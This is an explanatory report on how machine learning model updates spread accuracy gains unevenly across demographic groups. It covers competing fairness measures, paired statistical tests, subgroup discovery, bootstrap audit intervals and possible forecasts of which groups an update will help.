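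Metzger and colleagues also argue that adding hours of speech or more languages doesn't ensure a wider range of accents. Developers may not notice which accents are missing, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports addressed accents at all.

Covering every group well takes more than equal numbers of examples from each group, as the racially balanced X-rays show. This fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that a group's share of the training data matters little when a model already represents the groups in similar ways.

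More data can also provide coverage. A billion random photographs will contain about a thousand times as many pictures of any rare kind of home as a million will, even though the proportion stays the same. That may be why Instagram photographs helped poorer households only when a very large number of photographs were used. Collecting more data from the same source won't help people who hardly ever appear in it.

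The evidence that larger models narrow the gaps is weaker. The two Granite-Speech models use the same audio encoder, so they differ mainly in the size of the language model that turns the encoder's output into text. The larger model improved accuracy more for white speakers than for Black speakers, and it made more errors than the smaller one on both Indian and US accents.

Ginjala and colleagues give more credit to the encoder's design, especially how much it compresses the sound. Among models with roughly 2 billion parameters, the highest error rate for any accent was 1.8 times the lowest with light compression and 3.3 times with heavy compression. But the heavily compressed model had the smaller ratio for ethnicity, and the models were also trained on different recordings. The heart-rate models come closer to isolating the effect of capacity, and their results show the gap widening in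 some cases and narrowing in others.

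## Which comparison of gains to use

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 95% to 97% for group A and from 70% to 74% for group B. B gains twice as many percentage points as A, and the gap in accuracy narrows from 25 points to 23. But the update removes 40% of A's errors (from 5% to 3%) and only 13% of B's (from 30% to 26%). Members of B were 6 times as likely as members of A to get a wrong answer before the update, and they are 8.7 times as likely after it. Whether the update made the model more equal therefore depends on whether we compare the difference in accuracy or the ratio of error rates.

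Counting correct answers instead of errors reverses the trend in the ratio. A was 1.36 times as accurate as B before the update and 1.31 times as accurate after it. Health statistics have the same problem. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out that relative inequality depends on whether one counts people with a disease or people without it, and advises sticking to one definition.

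The accuracy gap can narrow even as the ratio of error rates rises. If A gains 2 points, the gap narrows when B gains more than 2, but the ratio falls only when B gains more than 12. In general, B must gain more points than A to narrow the gap, and more than A's gain multiplied by the old ratio of error rates to lower the ratio. The higher the old ratio, the wider the range of gains over which the two measures conflict.

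Public health researchers have debated for years whether to compare groups by differences or ratios, and Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, found no consensus. *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education* attributes one pragmatic argument for differences to Johan Mackenbach and colleagues, which is that relative gaps are harder to reduce while everyone's health is improving. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* notes that ratios are also very sensitive when the denominator is small. If group A's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and group B's from 20% to 12%, the ratio of B's rate to A's rises from 20 to 24, although B's rate fell by 8 percentage points and A's by half a point.

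Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, tested how much the choice of comparison affects readers. They showed 40 students the death rates of two invented populations before and after a health programme. When the difference in death rates had fallen but the ratio had risen, the students judged that inequality had increased in about a third of their answers. The researchers then gave half the students an extra graph of the ratio and the other half one of the difference. That share rose to 70% with the ratio graph and fell to 25% with the difference graph, although everyone could still see the same death rates. When both measures moved in the same direction, the choice of graph did not affect the answers.

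### The case for each comparison

The table applies five comparisons to the opening example. It assumes that no model could be more than 98% accurate for A or 76% for B.

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 2 | 4 | B gains more |
| Share of errors removed | 40% | 13% | A gains more |
| Share of the achievable gain | 2 of 3 points | 4 of 6 points | Equal |
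| Gain for the worst-off group | – | 4 | Depends on what other updates offer B |
| No group made worse | +2 | +4 | Passes |

The argument for comparing points is that each point means one more correct answer per hundred people, whichever group they belong to. If a correct answer is worth as much to one person as to another, equal gains in points give the average member of each group the same benefit. But equal gains may be impossible. Group A has only 5 points of error left, so it cannot match a 10-point gain for group B.

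Comparing the share of errors removed focuses on the people the old model got wrong. For every 100 such people, the update corrects a net 40 in A and 13 in B. This seems to give members of B a good reason to complain, although with an accuracy ceiling of 76%, the developer could have removed at most 20% of B's errors.

The share of the achievable gain allows for this ceiling, so it is a better test of whether the developer tried equally hard for both groups. Its weakness is that a low ceiling may itself be unfair. A lender that made the best possible use of thin credit files would score 100% on this measure, even though the borrowers need better records.

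The idea of helping the worst-off group most has a long history in philosophy. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, connect it to John Rawls's view that inequalities are acceptable if they benefit the disadvantaged. Applied strictly, the idea can lead to large losses for everyone else. Suppose another update would raise B to 74.5% but lower A to 90%. A developer who looked only at the worst-off group would choose this update, giving up seven points for A to gain half a point for B. Mittelstadt and colleagues also describe a milder view, prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off but still counts everyone's gains. A developer who held that view would probably reject the update.

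### Relative improvement as a bargain

The most developed argument for comparing shares of the achievable gain comes from Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*. They define a group's relative improvement as

relative improvement = (baseline error − new error) ÷ (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

Here "error" means average loss, such as squared error. The lowest achievable error is what the same type of model would reach if fitted to that group alone. The formula looks like Zhu and colleagues' benefit ratio, but the baseline is normally a trivial prediction, such as predicting the average income for everyone. The developer chooses the model that maximizes the smallest relative improvement across groups.

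Han and colleagues treat the choice of a shared model as a negotiation. Each group wants the model that suits it best, and if the groups can't agree, they all get the baseline. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that two bargainers should each receive the same fraction of the most they could hope for. With two groups, this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

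- **No waste:** no other available model would help one group without hurting the other.
- **Symmetry:** swapping the groups' names makes no difference.
- **Scale invariance:** measuring one group's errors in different units makes no difference.
- **Individual monotonicity:** a group never loses when more models become available, provided that the other group's best possible result stays the same.

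Other rules fail at least one condition. Equalising absolute gains violates scale invariance, and so does minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall of any group from its own best possible result. John Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, violates monotonicity. With three or more groups, no rule can satisfy all four conditions. Han and colleagues therefore weaken the monotonicity condition and raise the lowest share as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

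The argument depends mainly on scale invariance, which makes sense if we can't compare a unit of error in one group with a unit in another. But if a missed diagnosis is equally bad for a patient in either group, the number of missed diagnoses matters, and a scale-invariant rule doesn't account for it. Han and colleagues suggest that practitioners first decide which conditions matter for their use, and they don't claim that their rule is always best.

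The rule also guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the available models. Choosing the baseline would give every group a relative improvement of zero, so the best choice can't give any group less than that.

To see how often groups differ in what they could gain, Han and colleagues used 2018 American census survey data to predict the incomes of full-time employees. They tested all 50 states, split workers by sex or by race, and used one feature at a time: age, education, marital status, or whether the person was the household's main contact. For each of the resulting 400 configurations, they divided the possible improvement for men by that for women, or that for white workers by that for non-white workers.

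The ratio ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27% of configurations, and in 26% one group could gain more than twice as much as the other. Of those 104 cases, 91 came from splitting workers by race. Some of the extreme ratios may be due to sampling error.

In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for white workers. The two rules gave very different results:

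| Rule | White workers' relative improvement | Non-white workers' relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% | 82% |
| Maximin relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

Minimax regret left white workers with worse predictions than if the model had ignored age. But the percentages don't show how much each group gave up. The most that non-white workers could gain is about 10 times the most that white workers could gain. If white workers' largest possible gain is 1 unit, switching to equal shares gives them about 1.3 units and takes about 2.5 from non-white workers. Equal shares can therefore favour a group with little to gain.

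Single-feature models also exaggerate the problem. With all four features, the ratios in California were 1.22 by sex and 1.14 by race, but in North Dakota the ratio by race was still 0.32.

The rule is also difficult to apply to model updates, because Han and colleagues advise against using an existing shared model as the baseline. Such a model already reflects a compromise between the groups, and a group that likes that compromise would have no reason to bargain. Han and colleagues do, however, allow an old model that used fewer features, if it has a clear meaning as the starting point.

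The choice of baseline can change the result. In the opening example, both groups received two-thirds of the gain still available after the old model. If we instead start from a trivial model that is right half the time, A went from 94% to 98% of its total possible improvement and B went from 77% to 92%, so the update appears to favour B.

### Accepting a wider gap if every group gains

Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024) don't require gains to be equal in any sense. In *Positive-Sum Fairness*, they argue that a wider gap between groups is harmless if the update improves overall performance without making the model worse for any group. A developer compares candidate models by their overall gain and their smallest group gain. In the strict version, neither may be negative.

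Belhadj and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, using about 238,000 images for training and 3,403 for testing. Their baseline network used only the images. One alternative also used the patient's race, and another was trained in a way that discouraged it from picking up race from the image. For lung lesions, adding race widened the gap between racial groups but improved the network's ranking of patients in every group. Discouraging the use of race narrowed the gap, but at least one group did worse than under the baseline. A hospital that compared only the gaps would have chosen this last version despite the worse results for that group.

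The test set was small for this purpose. The researchers included any racial group with at least five patients who had the condition and five who didn't, so a few cases could determine whether the smallest gain was positive.

The main argument for positive-sum fairness is that rejecting such an update harms one group without helping another. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down. In their example, a system misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developer first improves detection for Black patients as far as possible, then closes the remaining gap by labelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk. More white patients go untreated, and no Black patient benefits. Keeping an old model because the new one helps only white patients would have the same effect.

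That comparison assumes nothing better is available. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a developer might temporarily withhold good performance from an advantaged group to pressure a company to build a model that works for everyone. A hospital could likewise refuse an update until the supplier improves it for the patients it serves badly. Some patients would miss a better diagnosis during the delay, so it is easier to justify if the supplier can fix the problem quickly.

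Positive-sum fairness can also let one group gain a lasting advantage. If two groups start with equal accuracy and five updates in a row each add two points for A and nothing for B, every update passes the test, but A ends up 10 points ahead. Even in a single update, the model with the largest overall gain may not be the one that most helps the smaller group. If A makes up 80% of the population, adding five points for A and none for B raises overall accuracy by 4 points, whereas adding one for A and three for B raises it by only 1.4. Belhadj and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may favour larger groups, and recommend using it alongside other measures.

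### Avoiding losses against the status quo

In *Loss-Aversively Fair Classification*, Ali, Zafar and colleagues (2019) start from the finding in behavioural economics that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. They call an update loss-averse if no group's rate of good outcomes falls, measured by the positive rate or the true positive rate, depending on the use. The rule concerns the decisions people receive, so a less accurate model can satisfy it.

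They tested the rule on census records, where the good outcome was a prediction of high income, and on records of people whom New York police stopped in 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. In the police data, the good outcome was a correct prediction that the person had no weapon.

| Model | Census: women, men | Census accuracy | Police stops: white, Black | Police accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
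| Ordinary | 8%, 26% | 84.6% | 69%, 82% | 74.4% |
| Trained for equal rates | 13%, 20% | 83.7% | 72%, 76% | 71.4% |
| Trained for equal rates with no group losing | 24%, 27% | 80.8% | 81%, 84% | 71.0% |

Training only for equal rates lowered the rate for whichever group had the higher rate before. Preventing that loss in the census data meant predicting high incomes for three times as many women as the ordinary model did. Accuracy was 3.8 points lower than the ordinary model's, so more of the changed predictions went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

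In the police data, preventing the loss seems to have lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 points. But about half of these cases involved a weapon, and the figures imply that the share of weapons the model detected fell from at least two-thirds to about 60%. Both racial groups had better outcomes by the chosen measure, while anyone whom an undetected weapon might harm was worse off.

The old model's results may not be worth preserving. For example, if a lender's old model approved many men who later defaulted, a rule based on the positive rate would stop the lender from correcting the mistake. Using the true positive rate avoids this because it counts only people who would repay. Neither version requires the lender to reduce an existing gap, so Ali and colleagues combine the rule with a separate requirement for equal rates.

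Loss aversion is also a trait of individuals, and a group's rate can rise even when many of its members lose a good outcome. Ali and colleagues say their idea could apply to individuals, but they tested it only on groups.

### Matching the comparison to the use

The choice of comparison sometimes makes little difference. Points gained and the share of errors removed favour the same group if the update removes a larger share of the worse-served group's errors, or if the better-served group gains more points. If the best possible model would make no errors, the share of the achievable gain is the same as the share of errors removed. If both groups have the same achievable gain, equal point gains are also equal shares of the achievable gain.

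A developer may have to choose between equal gains and equal shortfalls. A group's gain plus its remaining shortfall equals its achievable gain, so groups can have both equal gains and equal shortfalls only if their achievable gains are equal. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) proves this for scarce social services. In the opening example, B gained more than A (4 points against 2) but was left with a larger shortfall (2 points against 1).

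Mashiat and colleagues found the same conflict in records from a homelessness service. They measured each household's benefit as its estimated chance of leaving homelessness successfully, and compared households with children to those without. The actual allocation favoured one group when judged by gains over the least helpful service, and the other when judged by shortfalls from the most helpful service.

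**Scarce places.** When the number of places is fixed, one group can receive more only if another receives fewer. If a college's new model recognises ten more strong applicants from A, the college admits them instead of ten other people, some of whom may be from B. B can therefore lose places even if the model is as accurate for B as before, and checking that no group loses accuracy would miss this. Applying the loss-averse rule to the positive rate would be worse, because with the same applicants it would keep each group's share of places the same as under the old model.

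It is better to compare each group's true positive rate, in percentage points, because it shows how likely a qualified applicant is to get a place. Some loss for the advantaged group may also be justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of college sport, where men's teams have often had far more money than women's. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund every team at the men's level, so funding teams fairly means taking some money from the men's teams.

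In medical diagnosis, finding one patient's cancer doesn't usually prevent a doctor from finding another's, so there is a strong case for requiring that a model update make no group worse off. Among the updates that meet this requirement, a hospital has good reason to choose the one that helps the worst-served patients most. It should count missed cases per hundred patients with the disease, because the ratio of error rates between groups can get worse even when the hospital misses fewer cancers in every group. It should count false alarms separately.

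The hospital may not need to use one model for everyone. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* trains separate components for different groups and uses each one only where it passes a no-harm test. But if the hospital can scan only a fixed number of people, a better model for one group can push members of another group off the list.

**Convenience.** For a tool such as dictation software, most errors do little harm, and users can often keep the old version or switch to another product. A developer can then reasonably aim for the largest average gain, or for equal shares of the achievable gain. It matters more whether the product works well enough for each group to use. If the share of words it gets right rises from 70% to 74% for one group, people in that group may still find typing quicker, even though they gained more points than a group already well served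 that went from 95% to 97%. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group, which would reveal this problem.

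## How to detect and predict uneven gains before a new model is adopted

A developer can look for uneven gains before release by running the old and new models on the same labelled test set and comparing how the results change for each group. The test set must exclude anyone whose data were used to train either model or to choose between candidates. The calculation is simple, but the test set often includes too few people from a small group for a reliable comparison.

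### Testing both models on the same people

A paired test has five steps:

1. Run both models on everyone in the test set, with the decision threshold that each model would have in use.
2. In each group, count the positive flips (wrong to right) and the negative flips (right to wrong).
3. Work out each group gain from these counts.
4. Work out each gain's standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary from one sample of people to another.
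5. Subtract one group's gain from the other's and put an interval around the difference.

For a group of n people, with shares and gains written as decimals,

standard error = √((share of people who flip − gain²) ÷ n)

The groups contain different people, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate will contain the true difference in about 95% of samples.

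In the opening example, accuracy rose by 3 points for the 800 people in group A and by 1 point for the 200 in group B. Suppose that predictions flipped for 10% of group A and 15% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive flips | 52 | 16 |
| Negative flips | 28 | 14 |
| Gain (points) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard error (points) | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 95% interval (points) | 0.8 to 5.2 | −4.4 to 6.4 |

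The developer can be fairly confident that A gained, but B may have gained as much as six points or lost as much as four. The difference between the gains is 2 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 7.8, so the developer can't tell which group gained more. The developer would need about 17 times as many people, roughly 3,400 from B and 13,700 from A, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

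Testing both models on the same people narrows the interval for B's gain. If the developer had tested each model on a separate sample of 200 people from B, the interval would have been about 7.8 points either side instead of 5.4.

The interval also narrows when fewer predictions flip. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to match the old one's outputs, especially on examples the old one got right. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images and hardly changed the new network's error rate. At those flip rates, the interval for a group of 200 would shrink from about ±5.0 points to ±2.9.

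Testing a true positive rate is harder because only a group's actual positives count. Group B has 80 people who would repay, and if 12 of them flipped, the interval would extend about 8.5 points either side of the estimate. The formula also fails when flips are rare. With no flips among 200 people, it gives a zero-width interval, although up to about 1.5% of the wider group could still flip.

### When the data cannot settle the question

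*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison using intensive-care records. It adds age and race to a model that predicts whether a patient will stay more than three days. Accuracy rose by 0.26 percentage points across all 13,337 test patients but fell by 2.16 points, or 15 extra mistakes, for the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. If the added data changed the prediction for 10% of this group, the 95% confidence interval for the group's change in accuracy would run from −4.5 to 0.2 points, so even this loss could be due to chance.

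Cornelis and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any test. Suppose a developer has to decide whether every group gains at least ε or at least one group gains nothing. If the groups are equal in size, each must contain at least

ln(1 + 4 × number of groups × (1 − 2v)²) ÷ ln(1 + ε²)

people, where v is the highest error probability the developer will accept. With four groups, a 25% chance of error and a gain of 2 points, the minimum is about 4,000 people per group. In the hospital example, they set the required gain at only 0.2 points, which would take about 400,000 per group. With the data they had, any test could be wrong at least 40% of the time, when a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

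This limit describes the worst case, in which exactly one of the two models is right about each person. Real models agree about most people. If the two models disagreed about only 15% of people, the same calculation would give a minimum of about 600 people per group for a 2-point gain, though meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee a reliable test.

The choice of outcome also affects which groups gain. When the researchers predicted the length of stay itself instead of whether it exceeded three days, all four groups gained, and the young non-white patients gained most. Under their theory, nothing prevented testing that result, because a continuous error contains more information about each patient than a right or wrong answer.

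### Subgroups nobody named in advance

A paired test covers only the groups the developer thinks to check. Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, describe a way to search for other groups. They compared two methods of predicting which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. One was COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and the other was a count of prior offences.

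COMPAS was 66% accurate and the count was 64% accurate, but they disagreed about 32% of the 6,150 defendants. Because there were only two possible predictions, one method was right whenever the two disagreed. Switching from the count to COMPAS would therefore correct the prediction for about 17% of defendants and make it wrong for about 15%.

The search needs a measure of how the two models differ in fairness. For false positives, it is

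Δ = (new model's racial gap in false positive rate) − (old model's racial gap)

If the old model wrongly labels 40% of both Black and white non-reoffenders as high-risk, and the new model wrongly labels 50% of Black and 30% of white non-reoffenders that way, Δ is 20 points. Defendants whom both models classify the same way cancel out of Δ, so the search depends on those the models classify differently. It requires both models' predictions and the true outcomes, but no knowledge of how either model works.

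The procedure starts with all defendants and tests whether Δ varies with each recorded characteristic, such as sex, age band or type of charge. It splits the defendants on the characteristic with the strongest statistical evidence of a difference, then repeats the tests within each part. It stops when another split would make the parts too small, or when no remaining difference is significant after correcting for the number of tests. Finally, it merges parts whose differences are statistically significant but too small to matter.

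Chouldechova and G'Sell found seven subgroups with different values of Δ. Among young men, COMPAS had a large racial gap in false positives, while predictions based on the count of prior offences had almost none. The figure for all defendants did not reflect these differences.

They also compared two random forests that use census data to decide who is creditworthy. One used the same inputs as the other plus race and marital status, and it approved more men and more women overall. Among unmarried people with at least a college degree, it narrowed the gap between men and women considerably, but mostly because it approved far fewer men. The search can find where a gap changed, but a developer still has to look at each group's rates to see whether anyone benefited.

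A search for large differences tends to exaggerate the ones it finds, so the developer should repeat the paired test for those subgroups on new people. Discovered subgroups can show much larger gaps than named groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered subgroups, whereas Black patients, who had the largest disparity among the named groups, were only 3 points below average. Some of that range may be due to differences in how common the condition was, since it affected between 8% and 61% of patients depending on the discovered subgroup.

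Naming many subgroups in advance doesn't solve the problem of small samples. Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared a random forest with logistic regression for predicting in-hospital deaths, using about 50,000 admissions and 158 subgroups. In nine subgroups, the two models' AUCs differed by clearly more than a minimum set beforehand, but only one of the nine, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough to give a reliable result. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over ranked highest on Bonsu's index, which combines the difference between the models with the subgroup's death rate, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

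### Intervals that miss the truth

An interval can also be unreliable because of how the analyst constructs it. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated regularly updated models over ten periods and compared each with its unchanged original to measure how much updating changed the size of the gap in true positive rates between two groups. Because they had created the populations, they could check each interval against a close approximation of the true change.

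Both main intervals use the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the result for each. A percentile interval takes the middle 95% of those results. A basic interval flips that range around the original estimate. If the estimate is 2 and the percentile interval runs from −1 to 4, the basic interval has the same width but runs from 0 to 5.

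The table shows the results of 2,000 simulated audits, each with 1,250 people per period. An audit was conclusive if its interval showed that the gap had grown by more than half a point, shrunk by more than half a point, or changed by half a point at most.

| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
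| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic and percentile intervals should each have contained the true value 95% of the time. The basic interval led to a conclusion far more often, but 10.3% of those conclusions were wrong, compared with 3.7% for the percentile interval. Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were that updating had reduced the disparity when it had not. The percentile interval did not have better coverage in every simulation, so the results don't establish a general rule for choosing between them.

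The audits overestimated gaps on average, partly because they measured the size of a gap and ignored its direction. If the true gap is zero, sampling error makes some estimates positive and others negative, and these errors cancel on average. Once the analyst drops the minus signs, they all count as disparity. The overestimate is largest when the true gap is small.

Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the old model has a rate of 50% in both groups and the new one has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap grows by 5 points. With 500 people in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger, sampling error inflates the measured gap by an average of 1.99 points for the old model but only 0.04 for the new one. On average, the estimated increase is therefore about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimates more consistent but doesn't correct this bias. In simulated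 audits that did this, percentile intervals contained the true increase only 12% of the time.

The paired test described earlier avoids this bias because it subtracts one group's gain from the other's and keeps the sign, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative test set. In employment predictions from US census surveys, Ceross and Zhu found that updating reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally. When records were weighted by the number of people they represented, the gap grew by 0.53 points. Black people's false positive rate rose in both calculations.

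### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers often produce many candidate models and keep the one with the best test result, so some of its advantage will be luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) measured this effect in prompt optimization, where software rewrites the instructions given to a language model and keeps the version that works best. The model doesn't change, but comparing many prompts raises the same problem.

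Marchenko and Somov tested 36 new prompts for a language model that had to identify toxic comments about eight groups of people. They scored each prompt by its balanced accuracy on the group where it did worst, and the best one beat the original prompt by 1.9 points. To see how large a gain chance alone could produce, they repeatedly resampled the test comments, adjusted the results so that no prompt was truly better than the original, and recorded the largest gain each time. These gains averaged 2.7 points, so chance alone would typically produce a larger gain than the one they observed.

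The worst-performing group can also change when the model or prompt does. In a test on six languages, Amharic started with the lowest balanced accuracy, 72.1%. One prompt raised it by 6.1 points, but German slipped slightly and became the worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Amharic's gain was statistically significant, but the rise in the worst-group score was too small to distinguish from chance. Reporting the gain for the group that was worst at the start avoids this problem.

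Dividing the same test set into more groups makes a gain harder to detect. On a third task, the researchers found 17 statistically significant gains when they measured accuracy on the whole test set. When they split the same examples into ten random groups and measured accuracy on the worst group, they typically found none. The predictions had not changed, but each group's accuracy was measured on only a tenth of the examples.

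Four prompts produced significant gains for the group that was worst at the start. None of these gains carried over when the same prompts were tested on two other language models, and two of the prompts caused significant losses on at least one of those models. A developer who replaces the underlying model should therefore repeat the group tests even if the prompt stays the same.

### One update or one random seed

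A paired test compares two particular models, so it can't show whether a gain came from the intended improvement, such as more data, or from the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and other chance elements of training. Suppose that accuracy on group B varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points when the same model is retrained with different seeds. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a change of seed alone could easily produce a 2-point gain for B.

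Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that retraining with new random seeds can produce models with similar accuracy but materially different disparities between groups. A firm could therefore train many acceptable models and use the one with the smallest disparity. American discrimination law can hold a firm liable for refusing an alternative that meets its business needs with less disparate impact.

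They propose a rule for when to stop training new models. After each model, the firm calculates an upper limit on how much it can expect one more to reduce the disparity. It stops when that benefit is no longer worth the cost of training. On public credit and housing data, the expected improvement per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. The firm should measure the chosen model's disparity on new data, because the smallest of many measured disparities is usually partly due to luck.

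In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) find that choosing at random among approximately equally accurate models gives a much less fair result than choosing the fairest. But they count every possible set of yes-or-no answers for the people in a dataset as a model, and ordinary training could never produce many of those, so a developer who only changes the random seed would probably find less improvement. In large datasets, the average model in their set is less accurate than the best one by the full amount that their definition of "approximately equal" allows, so a model chosen from the set can be slightly less accurate than the best one.

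Retraining a model can change which group has the higher error rate. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) reports that among models retrained on different samples of the COMPAS data, some had higher false positive rates for white defendants and others for non-white defendants. The error rates were close to equal when averaged over many models.

How much retraining an evaluation needs depends on its purpose. A hospital deciding whether to install a finished model only has to test that model. A researcher who wants to claim that larger models favour the advantaged group should train both the small and the large version several times, then compare the average difference in group gains with the variation between runs.

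### Whether a fairer model exists

If a careful test shows that an update helps group A more than group B, the developer may reply that nothing better was possible. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test that reply. The null hypothesis, which the analyst tries to disprove, is that no permitted alternative would be more accurate for both groups and also reduce the disparity between them. The analyst can set how large each improvement must be, and can choose to require no gain in accuracy.

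The analyst splits the data at random, uses one part to build a promising alternative, and compares it with the current model on the other part. A bootstrap test then gives the p-value, which is how likely the observed improvements would be if the null hypothesis were true. Because a single split could favour the alternative by chance, the analyst repeats the procedure with several splits and takes the median p-value. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis only if the median is below 2.5%, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. Using the median also makes it harder to cheat by trying many splits and reporting the most favourable one.

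Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme. They rejected the null hypothesis and found that large improvements in fairness were possible without reducing accuracy. They could not establish that large improvements in accuracy were possible without reducing fairness.

Rejecting the null hypothesis is stronger evidence than failing to reject it, because a rejection means the analyst has built an alternative that did better on data it had not seen. A failure to reject may mean only that the analyst searched badly or had too little data, so the developer in the example can't cite it as proof that B's smaller gain was unavoidable.

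*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers an auditor who has to plan for future updates. An audit can take months, and the owner may want to change the model in the meantime. Earlier theory kept the audit valid by requiring the new model to give the same answers on the auditor's examples, which in practice ruled out most useful updates.

Ajarra and Basu's auditor instead receives a description of the models the owner might switch to and identifies those with the same statistical parity difference as the current one. "Weak" auditing requires finding one such model, and "strong" auditing requires finding them all. Both are possible with a limited number of examples if the set of potential models is finite. For infinite sets, weak auditing depends on a new measure of complexity, the SP dimension, and some sets are too complex for any auditor.

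The theory guarantees less than an organisation might want. In the opening example, a new model could still approve 50% of A and 44% of B, but approve different people and become less accurate for B. An auditor checking only statistical parity would accept the update because the approval rates had not changed.

### What could forecast a group's gain

All these tests require a finished new model or a serious candidate. A forecast would be more useful earlier, while a developer is deciding whether to collect more data, buy a larger model or combine several models. The table compares five possible predictors of uneven gains.

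| Predictor | When it is available | Needs true labels? | Test on updates not used to develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | Before the update | Yes | No direct test known, and its direction varies with the kind of update |
| Learning curve | After training on several smaller samples | Yes | Partial test, with unstable results |
| Data density | Before the update | No | None known |
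| Likelihood under the old model | Before the update | Yes | None known |
| Predictive diversity | After training at least two networks | Yes, in its log-likelihood form | None known |

**Baseline accuracy** is the easiest measure to obtain, but its relationship to later gains varies. Classes with higher baseline accuracy usually gained more in Zhu and colleagues' tests of semi-supervised learning, while those with lower baseline accuracy gained more in Ko and colleagues' tests of ensembles. Alloula and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they changed the mix of training data. A developer can use baseline accuracy to set an upper limit on a group's gain, but not to predict how much the group will gain from an update.

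**Learning curves** are the most direct way to forecast the effect of more data. Suppose group B's error rate is 26% with 500 training examples, 22% with 1,000 and 20% with 2,000. The first doubling removed 4 points and the second removed 2. If each doubling removes half as much as the one before, the next will remove 1 point.

Small measurement errors can ruin such a forecast. If the middle figure were 23% instead of 22%, each doubling would have removed 3 points, and the forecast would be a further drop of 3 points. If it were 21%, the forecast would be a drop of only 0.2 points. With 200 test cases from B, errors of that size would be common. Rolf and colleagues' pilot samples had the same problem. A learning curve also can't predict the effect of a new model design, because it describes only how the existing design responds to more data.

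Measuring **data density** requires no labels, but a forecast based on it would have to account for the type of update, because sparse groups respond differently to extra data and to a more flexible model. Existing work uses density for other purposes. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) used it to select training samples that covered a wider range of cases in census data. Compared with models trained on representative samples, models trained on these samples were less accurate for the state the data came from but more accurate for states with different populations. The choice of sample can therefore shift accuracy between populations, but the paper doesn't test whether a group's density predicts its gain.

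The **likelihood** the old model gave a person's true label might predict whether the model's prediction for them will flip. If that probability was 0.55 for a borrower, a small change could reverse the answer, whereas 0.95 leaves more room. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) calls an example's loss, which is closely related to likelihood, a strong predictor of negative flips, in which a correct prediction becomes wrong. It supports this by arguing that, with two possible answers, a negative flip can't happen if the new model's loss on that example is no higher than the old one's. That is true, but checking it requires the new model, so it doesn't forecast flips.

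Their experiments show that the idea is hard to apply to individuals. They trained image classifiers on 40% of the data, then retrained them after adding all the remaining examples from one group. On celebrity photographs, ordinary retraining changed accuracy by −4.7 to +7.9 points across groups defined by sex and hair colour. Retraining that tried to keep the loss from rising on each training example gave similar results, because success on those examples did not carry over well to new photographs. Retraining that aimed to reduce each group's average loss worked better, and the largest fall in accuracy was 1.5 points.

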